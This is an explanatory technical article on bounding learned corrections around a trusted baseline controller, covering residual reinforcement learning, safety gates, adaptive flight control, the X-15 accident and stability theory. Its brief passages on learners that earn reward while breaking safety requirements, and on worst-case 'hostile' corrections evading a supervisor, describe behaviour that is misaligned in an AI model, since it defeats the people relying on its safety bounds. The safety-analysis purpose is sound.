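# Confining learned components to bounded corrections on a verified baseline

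## What does it mean to confine learning to a bounded correction?

Engineers who want a machine to improve with experience but cannot tolerate its mistakes can split each decision between two parts. A trusted controller determines most of the output. A learned component, usually a neural network, may change that output, but only within a limit the engineers fix beforehand. The design comes from robotics and from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that studies controllers that adjust themselves as they run. Researchers now use or propose related designs for language models and for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions.

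A car's cruise controller makes a simple example. It measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver has chosen, and sets the throttle somewhere between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). Suppose an engineer adds a learned component that receives the same speed reading plus a map of the hills ahead, and lets it raise or lower the throttle by at most 0.05, or five percentage points. If the controller commands 0.17, the engine receives something between 0.12 and 0.22, whatever the network computes. In general:

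$$\text{action} = \text{baseline}(s) + \text{correction}(s), \qquad |\text{correction}(s)| \le \varepsilon$$

Here *s* is the state (the car's speed and whatever else the system measures) and ε, epsilon, is the limit. The baseline is the trusted part, and the correction, which engineers also call the residual, is what the learned part adds. The limit can be fixed or can scale with the baseline's output, and *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes both versions. At a throttle of 0.17, a relative limit of 5 percent would let the network change the throttle by less than one percentage point, and at zero throttle the network could not change it.

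Each part is a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state. An engineer writes the baseline's rule, while the learned rule usually comes from reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials it shifts towards actions that bring a higher total reward. For the cruise controller, the reward might subtract points for fuel burned and for straying from the chosen speed. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) added a learned policy to a hand-built robot controller in this way without an explicit limit, and *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) added the limit. The limit is there because the learner's actions are close to random early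 in training, and a random throttle command on a motorway could kill someone. A random change of five percentage points should be much less dangerous.

The effect of a bounded correction depends on the closed loop, in which the controller's action changes the car's speed and the new speed changes the controller's next action. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) gives equations for a 1,600-kilogram car that needs a throttle of about 0.17 to hold 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in fourth gear on a level road. If the baseline keeps the throttle fixed there and the learned component adds a constant 0.05, the car speeds up until drag balances the extra force, at about 25.6 metres per second (92 km/h). If the baseline instead reduces the throttle by 0.5 for each metre per second above the target speed, the car settles only 0.1 metres per second too fast, because the baseline's response cancels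 nearly the whole correction. A controller with integral action, which adds up past errors and keeps adjusting until they vanish, removes this remaining error. The correction is limited to 0.05 in all three cases, but its lasting effect on the speed ranges from 5.6 metres per second to zero.

### Three forms of the limit

A learned correction can be added to the baseline's action when that action is a number, such as a throttle setting or a motor torque. Even then, size can be the wrong thing to limit, because full throttle is harmless on an empty road but even light throttle is dangerous when the car ahead has just braked.

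A gate limits which actions the system may take. The learned component proposes a complete action, and a trusted check admits, changes or refuses it. If the check refuses the action, the system carries out a fallback, such as braking. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) derives the condition for such a check in a cruise controller that also keeps its distance from the car ahead. Roughly, the check admits an acceleration only if the gap at the next decision will still be larger than an emergency stop requires. The network may choose any action that passes, however far it is from the baseline. The related Simplex architecture switches between whole controllers, from an advanced one to a verified backup.

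Language models need a different kind of bound, because a correction such as 0.05 can't be added to a word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, so the bound applies to those probabilities. A retrained model has to stay close to a trusted one, either for every output or on average, with the average usually measured by the KL divergence. For example, if no output may become more than twice as probable as it was under the trusted model, an answer that the trusted model gives once in 10,000 tries can appear at most twice in 10,000. The baseline here is a fixed reference and does not act alongside the learned policy.

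### Three claims, one of them easy to overlook

In every form, the attraction is that people can trust the system without understanding the learned component. That trust rests on three separate claims:

- **Baseline claim:** the trusted policy, acting alone, is safe.
- **Limit claim:** nothing that happens inside the learned component can push the correction past ε.
- **Combination claim:** a safe baseline plus any correction within the limit is still safe.

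The limit claim is usually the easiest to establish because it concerns a small piece of ordinary software, not the network. One line of code can reduce any correction larger than ε to ε. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) instead builds the limit into the learned part by capping its input features, its weights and the gain that multiplies the result, so the product of the caps bounds the correction.

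The combination claim does not follow from the other two, because a safe baseline may have no margin for even a small correction. Suppose the cruise controller's brakes can take at most 5 metres per second off the car's speed each second, and the car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. Stopping takes 40 metres, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A baseline that brakes fully at exactly 40 metres is provably safe, since the car always stops at the lorry's bumper. If a learned component then reduces the braking by 5 percent, which is within its limit, stopping takes 42.1 metres and the car hits the lorry at about 4.5 metres per second, or 16 km/h.

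A wider margin would rescue that example. Other systems have a worse problem, because their tendency to recover weakens as they move off course. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (2023) gives a case that fits on one line:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x}{1+x^2} + w$$

Here *x* is the distance from the target and *w* is the correction. When *w* is zero, *x* shrinks towards zero from any starting point. The pull towards the target is strongest at *x* = 1, where it equals 0.5, and weakens further out. A constant correction of 0.05 is almost harmless near the target, where the system settles about 0.05 away. Beyond *x* ≈ 20, the correction exceeds the pull, and a system that would have returned without the correction drifts away forever. A smaller constant correction moves this threshold further out but does not remove it. *Stability and stabilization* gives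 a more extreme example, in which a system that is stable from every starting point goes to infinity in finite time under a constant input of 1.

So the claim about the combination needs its own argument, which has to cover the worst correction the limit allows. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning in robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), states that adding a learned correction does not guarantee stability, and that a formal assurance needs explicit assumptions about the system's dynamics, the feedback and the bound. Control engineers often treat the correction as a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and tune the baseline to absorb it. *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach but notes that bounds that work for any application are hard to develop. Its analysis covers linear systems, in which effects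 stay proportional to causes.

Some recent designs derive the limit on the correction from the safety argument. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) uses a stability proof for a robot arm to calculate how much disturbance the baseline can absorb while the error stays within a chosen radius, then clips the learned action to that limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts from a certified controller and a correction of zero, which makes the initial system trivially safe. This starting point does not keep the system safe during training, so the method also has to project the learned part back to a safe version as training goes on.

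### What "verified" can mean

People call a baseline "verified" on very different kinds of evidence. The strongest is a proof, which is always about a mathematical model. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car controller never runs into the car ahead on a single lane, however long the trip. The proof assumes that the controller runs at least once in every interval of a stated length, that the car's braking power never falls below a stated minimum, that the car in front never brakes harder than a stated maximum, and that the trip begins with enough distance between the cars for braking to prevent a collision.

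They then examined the driving simulator from the same case study and found that its "brake" command could make the car accelerate. The command lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 got a new target of 15 and sped up to reach it. The theorem was correct, but its model of the car did not match the simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states the general rule that a formal guarantee applies only under its assumptions about the state, the dynamics, the uncertainty, the constraints and the disturbances.

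Testing is a weaker grade of verification. Gao and colleagues explain that if *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. The exact bound is 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest that if a self-driving car goes a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, since by the 3/*n* rule the same record is compatible with a rate of three in a million. They add a more important caveat, that the figure holds only while conditions stay the same. It may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

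The work on the highway controller shows that passing tests does not prove a controller safe. Prebet and colleagues trained an improved neural network that drove 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. They then searched its inputs systematically for violations of the proved safety condition, and used what they found to produce 8,713 crashes in the same kind of traffic. In 40 of those, even full braking ended in a collision, which they traced to the simulator's coarse time steps. When they made the steps finer, the network still crashed in nearly all of these cases. The crash-free test result was accurate only for the starting positions that the tests happened to sample.

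Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing, and levels 6 to 8 add mathematical statements about how much of the input space the tests will cover. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to a model of the world, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

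Trust from past use, which is often all that "trusted" means, ranks near the bottom of this scale because usually nobody has counted the trials or recorded the conditions. Past use still has some value as evidence, since a cruise controller with decades on the road has been used in situations that no test designer thought of. But that evidence covers only the baseline. A correction may take the system into states the baseline never encountered, so a long history without failures provides very little evidence for the combination claim.

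### Harm and usefulness

Whether the design is worth having depends on its harm and its usefulness. Harm is damage to people, property or other systems, weighted by how likely and how severe it is. Usefulness is how well the system does its task. Only the gain over the baseline alone counts, since the baseline is available without any learning.

Performance and safety need separate measurements, because a learner can improve one at the expense of the other. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning without a safety constraint earned high rewards while breaking the safety requirements. A common remedy is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected damage from unsafe events below a limit. This controls only the average, and an average limit of one unit of damage per run allows 999 clean runs and one that does 1,000 units of damage, so the worst case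 needs attention too. Harm is also harder to specify than a throttle setting. A collision is easy to define, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on a great many facts about the world, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. Measurable stand-ins for harm also tend to stop tracking actual harm once a system optimises against them.

Sometimes safety and reward improve together. The first network that Prebet and colleagues trained crashed in 99.6 percent of runs behind a hard-braking car. With a gate and a braking fallback, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

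More often, limiting the harm from learning also limits the benefit. With ε at zero, the system does exactly as much harm as the baseline and gains nothing from learning. A baseline that absorbs every disturbance comes close to the same result at any ε it can absorb, because it also cancels the learner's useful corrections. If the learned component in the car found that a steady 21 metres per second on some stretch saved fuel, a controller with integral action would bring the speed back to 20 every time.

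## What did flight control learn from controllers that adjust themselves?

The same movement of an aircraft's tail turns the aircraft sharply in dense air and hardly at all near the edge of space, so a controller that suits one altitude can be far too weak or too violent at another. In the 1950s engineers began to build autopilots that changed their own gains in flight. A gain is the number by which a controller multiplies a measurement to get a command. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each gain in the direction that reduced the squared error between the actual and the desired response. The rule could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). During the 1960s researchers started to derive the adjustment from a stability proof instead. According to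 *Adaptive Control* (2024), full proofs for controllers that work in discrete steps, as a computer does, arrived only at the end of the 1970s.

### Model reference adaptive control

The standard design is model reference adaptive control, and a system with one variable is enough to show how it works. Let *x* be the rate at which an aircraft rolls and *u* the command to its control surfaces:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x + u$$

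The designer does not know *a*. If it is positive, a small roll grows by itself. The designer does know how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot's command *r*, and writes this down as a reference model:

$$\frac{dx_m}{dt} = -2x_m + r$$

The controller is *u* = *kx* + *r*, with an adjustable gain *k*. The aircraft would behave exactly like the model if *k* equalled −2 − *a*, a value usually written *k*\*. For an unstable aircraft with *a* = 1, *k*\* is −3. The controller cannot calculate *k*\*, but it can run the reference model alongside the aircraft and measure the tracking error, *e* = *x* − *x*<sub>m</sub>. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

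$$\frac{de}{dt} = -2e + (k-k^*)\,x$$

The update law for the gain is

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = -\gamma\, e\, x$$

where γ, gamma, sets the speed of learning. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than the model, the law lowers *k*, which makes the controller push back harder.

The proof that this works uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a system with friction and never rises. Here it is

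$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -2e^2$$

The rate of change is this simple because the update law makes the two terms containing *k* − *k*\* cancel. Since *V* cannot rise, its starting value limits how large the error can get and how far the gain can be from *k*\*. A short additional argument shows that the error shrinks to zero for any bounded command. None of this requires knowing *a*.

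If the aircraft starts with no error and a gain of zero, the error can never exceed 3/√γ, which is 3 for γ = 1 and 0.3 for γ = 100. Very fast learning therefore seems desirable. However, the proof does not guarantee that the gain becomes correct, because *dV/dt* does not contain the gain's own error. The aircraft can follow the model perfectly with a wrong gain, and *k* is certain to reach *k*\* only if the commands vary enough to reveal it, a condition called persistent excitation.

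### Drift

The proof assumes that the equation for the aircraft is exact, that the measurements contain no noise, and that the actuators deliver whatever the controller commands. If a steady gust adds a constant *v* to the roll equation, *dV/dt* becomes −2*e*² + *ev*, which is certain to be negative only while the error is larger than *v*/2. Below that, *V* can rise, and the gain can move away from *k*\* while the error stays small, a problem engineers call parameter drift.

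The gain's drift is easiest to see when the pilot commands no roll. The reference model stays at zero, the error equals *x*, and the update law becomes *dk/dt* = −γ*x*², which is never positive. Any gust or sensor noise that keeps the reading away from zero lowers the gain, and nothing raises it again. With *a* = 1, γ = 1, a constant gust of 1 and a starting gain of −3, the gain falls to about −23 in an hour and −65 in a day. Over the same day the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.016, so an engineer who watched only the tracking error would think the controller was improving.

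This drift would do no harm in the equation above, because every gain below −1 is stable. But real actuators take time to respond. If the actuator has two successive lags of a tenth of a second each, which the designer left out as too fast to matter, the loop is stable only for gains between −1 and about −16. The drifting gain passes −16 after roughly 20 minutes, and the aircraft then rolls back and forth more than once a second, further each time.

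Charles Rohrs and colleagues published counterexamples of this kind in 1982 and 1985. They simulated adaptive controllers that had stability proofs, but gave the controlled system fast dynamics that the designer had not modelled. An ordinary sinusoidal command or a small disturbance was then enough to make the system unstable. One cause was drift in the gains. The other was a command at a frequency where the unmodelled dynamics delay the response by half a cycle. The output then moves down when the controller pushes up, so the update law adjusts the gain the wrong way. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain drift as a form of windup, in which the update law keeps adding up small errors that no change of gain can remove. They consider unmodelled dynamics a considerably harder problem than bounded disturbances.

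### Repairs, and what each one costs

Most of the repairs subtract a further term from the update law. Projection stops the gain at the edge of an interval that the designer has chosen in advance. Leakage, also known as sigma-modification, subtracts σ*k*, which pulls the gain steadily back towards zero. A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small enough for the disturbance alone to explain it. For the same gust, they work out as follows:

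| Update law | Gain after an hour | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| No repair, ignoring the actuator's lags | −23 | 0.05 |
| Projection onto the interval from −10 to 0 | −10 | 0.11 |
| Leakage with σ = 0.01 | −5.3 | 0.23 |
| Dead zone of 0.5 | −3 | 0.50 |

All three keep the gain well away from −16, but the aircraft follows its model less closely. They also differ in what the designer has to know. Projection needs an interval that includes *k*\* and excludes the unstable gains, which is hard to choose without knowing about the actuator's lags. A dead zone requires a bound on the disturbance. Leakage requires neither, but it makes the controller lose what it has learned. In calm air, with no error to learn from, the gain in this example would decay from −3 to −1 in under two minutes. The aircraft would then become unstable, and the controller would have to learn the gain again from the resulting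 roll.

It took a long time to prove that projection handles Rohrs's example. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that projection keeps a one-variable system bounded under any command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes his. They describe most of the earlier answers as qualitative, valid only near a starting point, or dependent on persistent excitation. Boundedness is still a weak guarantee for an aircraft, because a bounded roll rate can be large enough to tear the wings off.

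L1 adaptive control lets the gain estimates change quickly but restricts the correction. A fixed low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones, sits between the adaptive part and the actuator. In the example, the dangerous oscillation has a frequency of about 9 radians per second, and a simple filter with its cut-off at 2 would let through only about a fifth of a correction at that frequency. The controller can therefore learn quickly without moving the control surfaces quickly, but it cannot compensate for anything that changes faster than the filter allows. Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) tested this design in flight on Rohrs's counterexample in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*. The team included Lena Valavani, one of Rohrs's original co-authors.

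### A bounded gain does not bound the command

None of these repairs limits the size of the correction, as the cruise controller's 0.05 did. Projection caps the gain, but the command is the gain times the state. With *k* no lower than −10, a roll rate of 0.1 produces a correction of at most 1, but a roll rate of 50 can produce one of 500. The L1 filter limits how fast the correction changes, but a slow correction can still be very large. The theory bounds the command by proving that the state stays bounded as well as the gain. This guarantee depends on all the proof's assumptions, so it is least reliable when the aircraft is already behaving in a way that nobody modelled.

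The actuators do impose a hard limit, which can make things worse. If the control surfaces can deliver no more than 1 in either direction, an aircraft with *a* = 1 cannot recover from any roll rate above 1, because *x* + *u* stays positive whatever the controller does. The growing error also drives the update law, which changes the gain as if the gain had caused it. Later designs estimate how much of the error comes from the saturated actuator and exclude that part from learning.

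### The X-15 accident

Saturation of this kind destroyed an aircraft in 1967, before most of the theory existed. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that was launched from under the wing of a B-52 and flew to the edge of space. The third of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, a self-adjusting controller made by Honeywell. The MH-96 had a reference model but no update law derived from a stability proof. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain until the loop that moved the control surfaces began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and was meant to hold the gain there. A filter picked out the oscillation at the expected frequency, and the controller lowered the gain when the oscillation was strong and raised it when the oscillation was weak.

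Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways this mechanism went wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some of the frequency the filter passes, so they pushed the gain too low. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, and then the gain rose past the point of instability.

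The MH-96 also had a nominal limit on its authority. Its servos could move a control surface at most 15 degrees from a trim position. But the designers wanted the controller to have the full range in pitch, so they added a second loop that moved the trim position to follow the controller's commands. The pilot could also order larger movements through the mechanical linkage, which immediately saturated the electronics. NASA concluded that with this arrangement the system's command and authority limits had "no real meaning". On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch commands had used up all the movement of the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll.

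Most of the time the controller worked well. During re-entry it damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s did, and NASA considered it the better system for flights out of the atmosphere. Pilots rated the two kinds of controller about the same in the other phases of flight. By November 1967 it had flown 64 times without the loss of an aircraft. Even if those flights were independent trials under identical conditions, that record would be compatible with a loss rate of up to 4.6 percent per flight.

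The 65th flight, on 15 November, carried Major Michael Adams to 81 kilometres. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft for nearly three minutes. The noise lowered the MH-96's gains, and the average gain determined when the aircraft switched on its reaction controls, the small rockets that steer it where the air is too thin for control surfaces. The rockets were off for most of the time Adams needed them, and no cockpit light indicated this.

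Adams switched to a separate manual control for the rockets. He then apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways at an altitude of about 73 kilometres, where it entered a spin. He came out of the spin at around 36 kilometres. During the spin, the large motions and commands had hidden the oscillation that normally brought the gain down, so the gain had risen to its maximum. As the air thickened, the controller drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up and Adams was killed. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) puts the start of this oscillation at 10:34:37 and the start of the break-up at 10:34:54.

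Investigators have divided the blame differently over the years. The original accident board held that Adams lost control because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to his workload. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the adaptive controller was not solely to blame, since separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster servos, would have prevented this particular failure. But they did not clear the controller, because adaptation was supposed to cope with such practical compromises.

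Barshi and colleagues shifted more of the responsibility to the system and the ground crew. They say that the arcing set off the accident, that NASA's management had failed to require environmental tests of the experiment that caused the arcing, and that ground control kept telling Adams he looked good despite clear signs of trouble. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the planned manoeuvres, which leaves open whether it did during the descent. They are definite that the oscillation produced by the MH-96 controller broke up the aircraft, and they think Adams would probably have avoided it if he had disengaged the controller when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) adds that the electrical,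 control and instrument failures strongly influenced the pilot's decisions. That makes it hard to treat "pilot error" as a separate cause.

Adams recovered from the spin, but the controller, which had not started the accident, then made it fatal. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, count the accident as the only loss of a crew in an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

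In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the lost X-15's flight with a reconstructed MH-96 and then with a newer controller. The newer controller added an adaptive correction to a conventional baseline controller. The correction was meant to restore the baseline's normal behaviour, and its learning accounted for saturated actuators. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden loss of 80 percent of the effectiveness of one tail surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while the newer controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that with modern methods every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

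That conclusion goes well beyond what the simulation showed. In NASA's account of the flight, the noise lowered the gains and switched off the rockets, with no lasting damage to a tail surface. The simulated aircraft also never came out of its spin, whereas the real one came out and then broke up. The result is good evidence that the newer design handles a damaged control surface better than the MH-96, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened to Adams.

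### NASA's later flight tests

Later experiments mostly kept a conventional controller and added a learning component to it, so that pilots could fly with and without adaptation. In 2006 NASA let a neural network learn in real time aboard a modified F-15 while engineers injected faults through the flight control system. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a test that simulated a stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces, frozen in place. Pilots flew in formation with the network on and off. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, by Bosworth, describes a second test, in which the aircraft abruptly became less stable in pitch. The network worked inside a controller that uses a model of the aircraft to calculate which surface movements will produce the desired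 motion. It ran on a research processor that had no backup, according to *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues.

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, NASA's Burken, Hanson and colleagues said cautiously that the first flights had shown a potential for better performance. They then revised the network and compared different versions in flight.

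The L1 tests used AirSTAR, NASA's programme for flying a small turbine-powered model of an airliner, where a crash would be expensive but would kill no one. *Flight Test of an L(sub 1) Adaptive Controller on the NASA AirSTAR* (Gregory, 2010) reported on piloted tasks, and further flights covered landings from an offset approach. *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation* (Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky) used the same model aircraft to compare a robust baseline controller with and without a different adaptive correction. Nine controllers from several research groups did well enough in simulation to qualify for AirSTAR flights. Pilots cleared only the L1 controller for flight in and beyond a stall, where the airflow over the wing breaks down and a baseline designed for normal flight is least accurate. Adaptation should be most useful there, so this is probably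 the programme's most encouraging result.

In 2015 an evaluation team made eight touch-and-go landings in a full-size aircraft with an L1 controller engaged, some with injected failures. All eight were clean, but a sample this small is compatible with a landing failure rate of up to 31 percent.

L1 control has also served as the trusted part of a system. In NASA's Learn-to-Fly concept, an aircraft takes off without the usual aerodynamic model and builds one in flight. *L1 adaptive control within Learn-to-Fly* describes adding an L1 controller to provide robustness while that model is still poor. This required extending L1 theory, because the reference system changed whenever the aircraft updated its model.

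Certification remained the obstacle for ordinary aircraft. In 2010, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues identified the missing step as a set of analysis tools for nonlinear controllers comparable to those engineers already use for linear ones. A controller that changes its own gain is nonlinear even when the aircraft is linear, because it computes its command by multiplying two quantities that both vary. The researchers proposed L1 control to close some of that gap.

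## What does a limit on the correction guarantee in a physical system?

Engineers who limit a learned correction usually calculate how far the worst signal within the limit could push the system. The result holds for every network, including an untrained one, so they don't need to analyse the network itself. Even a controller that adjusts its own gain is hard to analyse, and a neural network with thousands of weights is much harder.

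A system with one variable shows the calculation. Let *x* be the distance from the target, which changes in steps:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.8x + w + r$$

The baseline removes a fifth of the distance at every step. The natural disturbance *w* is never larger than 0.1 in either direction, and the correction *r* is never larger than ε. In the worst case both push the same way at every step, and the state moves outwards until the fifth that the baseline removes equals the combined push. In the long run, therefore,

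$$|x| \le \frac{0.1+\varepsilon}{0.2} = 5(0.1+\varepsilon)$$

If *x* has to stay between −1 and 1, ε can be at most 0.1, because the disturbance alone can hold *x* at 0.5 and the learner's correction can then add no more than another 0.5.

### Input-to-state stability

The general form of this property is input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, according to *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024). For systems that move in steps, *Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) gives a definition that amounts to

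$$|x(k)| \le \beta\big(|x(0)|,\,k\big) + \gamma\big(\max|\text{input}|\big)$$

The function β bounds the effect of the starting point and shrinks to zero as the number of steps *k* grows. The function γ bounds the lasting effect of the input. It is zero for zero input and grows with the input's size. In the example, β is 0.8<sup>*k*</sup> times the starting distance, and γ is 5 times the largest combined push.

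The input can be any signal of the stated size, including one that responds to the state. Suppose the network learns the harmful rule *r* = 0.3*x*. Without a limit, the system becomes *x*<sub>next</sub> = 1.1*x* + *w*, and deviations grow forever. With a limit of 0.1, the correction stops growing once *x* passes 0.33, and the state settles at 0.5 if there is no disturbance. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* describes the small-gain theorem, under which two stable systems that feed into each other remain stable if their effects on each other are weak enough. With a hard limit on the correction, engineers don't need to check this condition for the network.

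The definition requires only that some γ exists. Sontag says plainly that the theory is about existence and not exact values, but an engineer who has to choose ε needs the value. It can also change quickly with ε. One of Sontag's examples is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\arctan x + u$$

The pull towards zero never exceeds 1.57, so a constant input *u* of 2 makes the state grow without bound, and the system is not input-to-state stable. Limiting *u* can keep the state bounded. With a limit of 1, a state that starts near zero stays within 1.56 of zero. Raising the limit by 50%, to 1.5, lets the state reach 14.1, about nine times as far.

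Sontag also describes a robot arm that rotates and extends. A standard controller brings it to any fixed target, but some moving targets that stay within a bounded range cause a resonance in which the motion grows without limit. Ordinary targets rarely have the timing to cause this, but a learned component that observes the arm and adjusts its target could find that timing. Random corrections would therefore be a poor test of the design's worst case.

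### The limit depends on the baseline's spare authority

Some machines move away from their target unless a controller holds them back. In the system

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u + r$$

a deviation grows by a fifth at every step, and the baseline's push *u* can be at most 1 in either direction. Stopping the growth takes a push of 0.2 times the distance, so the baseline can cope with distances up to 5. If a hostile correction of 0.5 cancels half of its push, the recoverable range shrinks to 2.5. In general it is 5(1 − ε).

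From a distance of 3, the baseline alone would bring the state to 2.6 at the next step and to 2.12 after that. With the hostile correction, the state goes to 3.1, then to 3.22. After nine steps it is beyond 5, and switching off the learned component no longer helps. The drift is only 0.1 in the first step, and a supervisor would have eight steps to notice it.

The largest permissible limit is the push the baseline has left at the edge of the permitted range after holding the system in place and countering the natural disturbance. In the first system, the baseline pulls back by 0.2 at a distance of 1, and the disturbance can use up 0.1 of that, which leaves 0.1 for the correction. If the second system has to stay within 3, holding it there takes 0.6 of the available push and leaves 0.4, less any disturbance. A rule such as "5 percent is safe" therefore can't be judged without knowing the baseline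 and the machine. A more forceful baseline leaves more room for correction. If the first system's baseline removed half the distance at each step instead of a fifth, the long-run bound would be 2(0.1 + ε), and ε could rise to 0.4.

The order in which the software caps the command and adds the correction can also matter. Suppose the actuator in the second system can deliver a total push of at most 1. If the software caps the baseline's command at 1 and then adds the correction, an opposing correction of 0.5 can halve the push. If it adds the correction first and caps only the total, the baseline can command 1.5, and the actuator still delivers its full push of 1. The recoverable range then stays at 5 with the same limit on the correction.

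### Absolute and relative limits

So far ε has been an absolute limit. With a relative limit, a fixed fraction *p* of the baseline's command, the system receives

$$\text{action} = \text{baseline}(s)\times(1+p\,n), \qquad -1\le n\le 1$$

where *n* is the network's output. In the first system, with *p* at 20 percent, the baseline removes between 16 and 24 percent of the distance at each step. The system therefore keeps shrinking its deviations whatever the network does, and without a disturbance it returns exactly to the target. Under an absolute limit, a bad network could hold it 5ε away indefinitely. With the natural disturbance present, *p* can go up to 50 percent before *x* can leave the range from −1 to 1. At the edge of that range, 50 percent of the baseline's command is 0.1, the same as the absolute limit.

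Staessens and colleagues proposed the relative version in *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning*. They used a Lyapunov argument, of the kind used in adaptive control, to prove stability for a broad class of mechatronic closed loops, in which a controller drives a mechanism through a motor. They then tested the method on a slider-crank, the mechanism that connects a piston to a rotating shaft, and examined how the limits affected safety during learning and performance afterwards. *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in that work, relative limits let the trained network improve more on the baseline for the same loss of performance during exploration.

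*Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* points out that the method relies entirely on a baseline that is already stable and can reject disturbances. For a machine that is unstable without control, a relative limit can be more dangerous than an absolute one. If the baseline in the second system pushes back by 0.4*x*, deviations shrink by a fifth per step. A network that is allowed to remove 60 percent of that push can instead make deviations grow by 4 percent per step, however small they are at first. An absolute limit of 0.1 would keep the same system within 0.5 of its target.

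When controllers are nested, each learned correction can stay within its own limit while the machine as a whole moves much further than any one limit suggests. In a motor drive, for example, an outer controller for speed may set the target of an inner controller for torque, and a designer can add a learned correction at each level. The same paper derives a worst-case formula for the combined effect. If three nested loops track their targets exactly and each passes on half of any disturbance, equal corrections at all three levels have at most 0.875 times the effect of one such correction. If each loop instead amplifies disturbances by half, the combined effect can be 7.1 times that of one correction.

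### A limit calculated from a stability proof

A fixed limit has to be small enough for the least favourable state, and it wastes authority everywhere else. In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, Kim and colleagues derived a limit that changes with the state of a robot arm with six joints. The baseline combines a predictive controller with a disturbance observer, which estimates outside forces so that the controller can cancel them. The proof uses the predictive controller's cost as its Lyapunov function. It assumes that the baseline lowers this cost by at least *c*|*x*|² at each step, where *x* combines the errors in the joints' positions and speeds, and that a leftover torque *d* raises it by at most *g*|*d*|. For a chosen radius *R*, the learned torque must then satisfy

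$$|r| \le \frac{c}{g}\left(|x|^2 - R^2\right)$$

and must be zero within *R* of the target. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* similarly sets its correction to zero in a small region around the target, where the certified controller acts alone.

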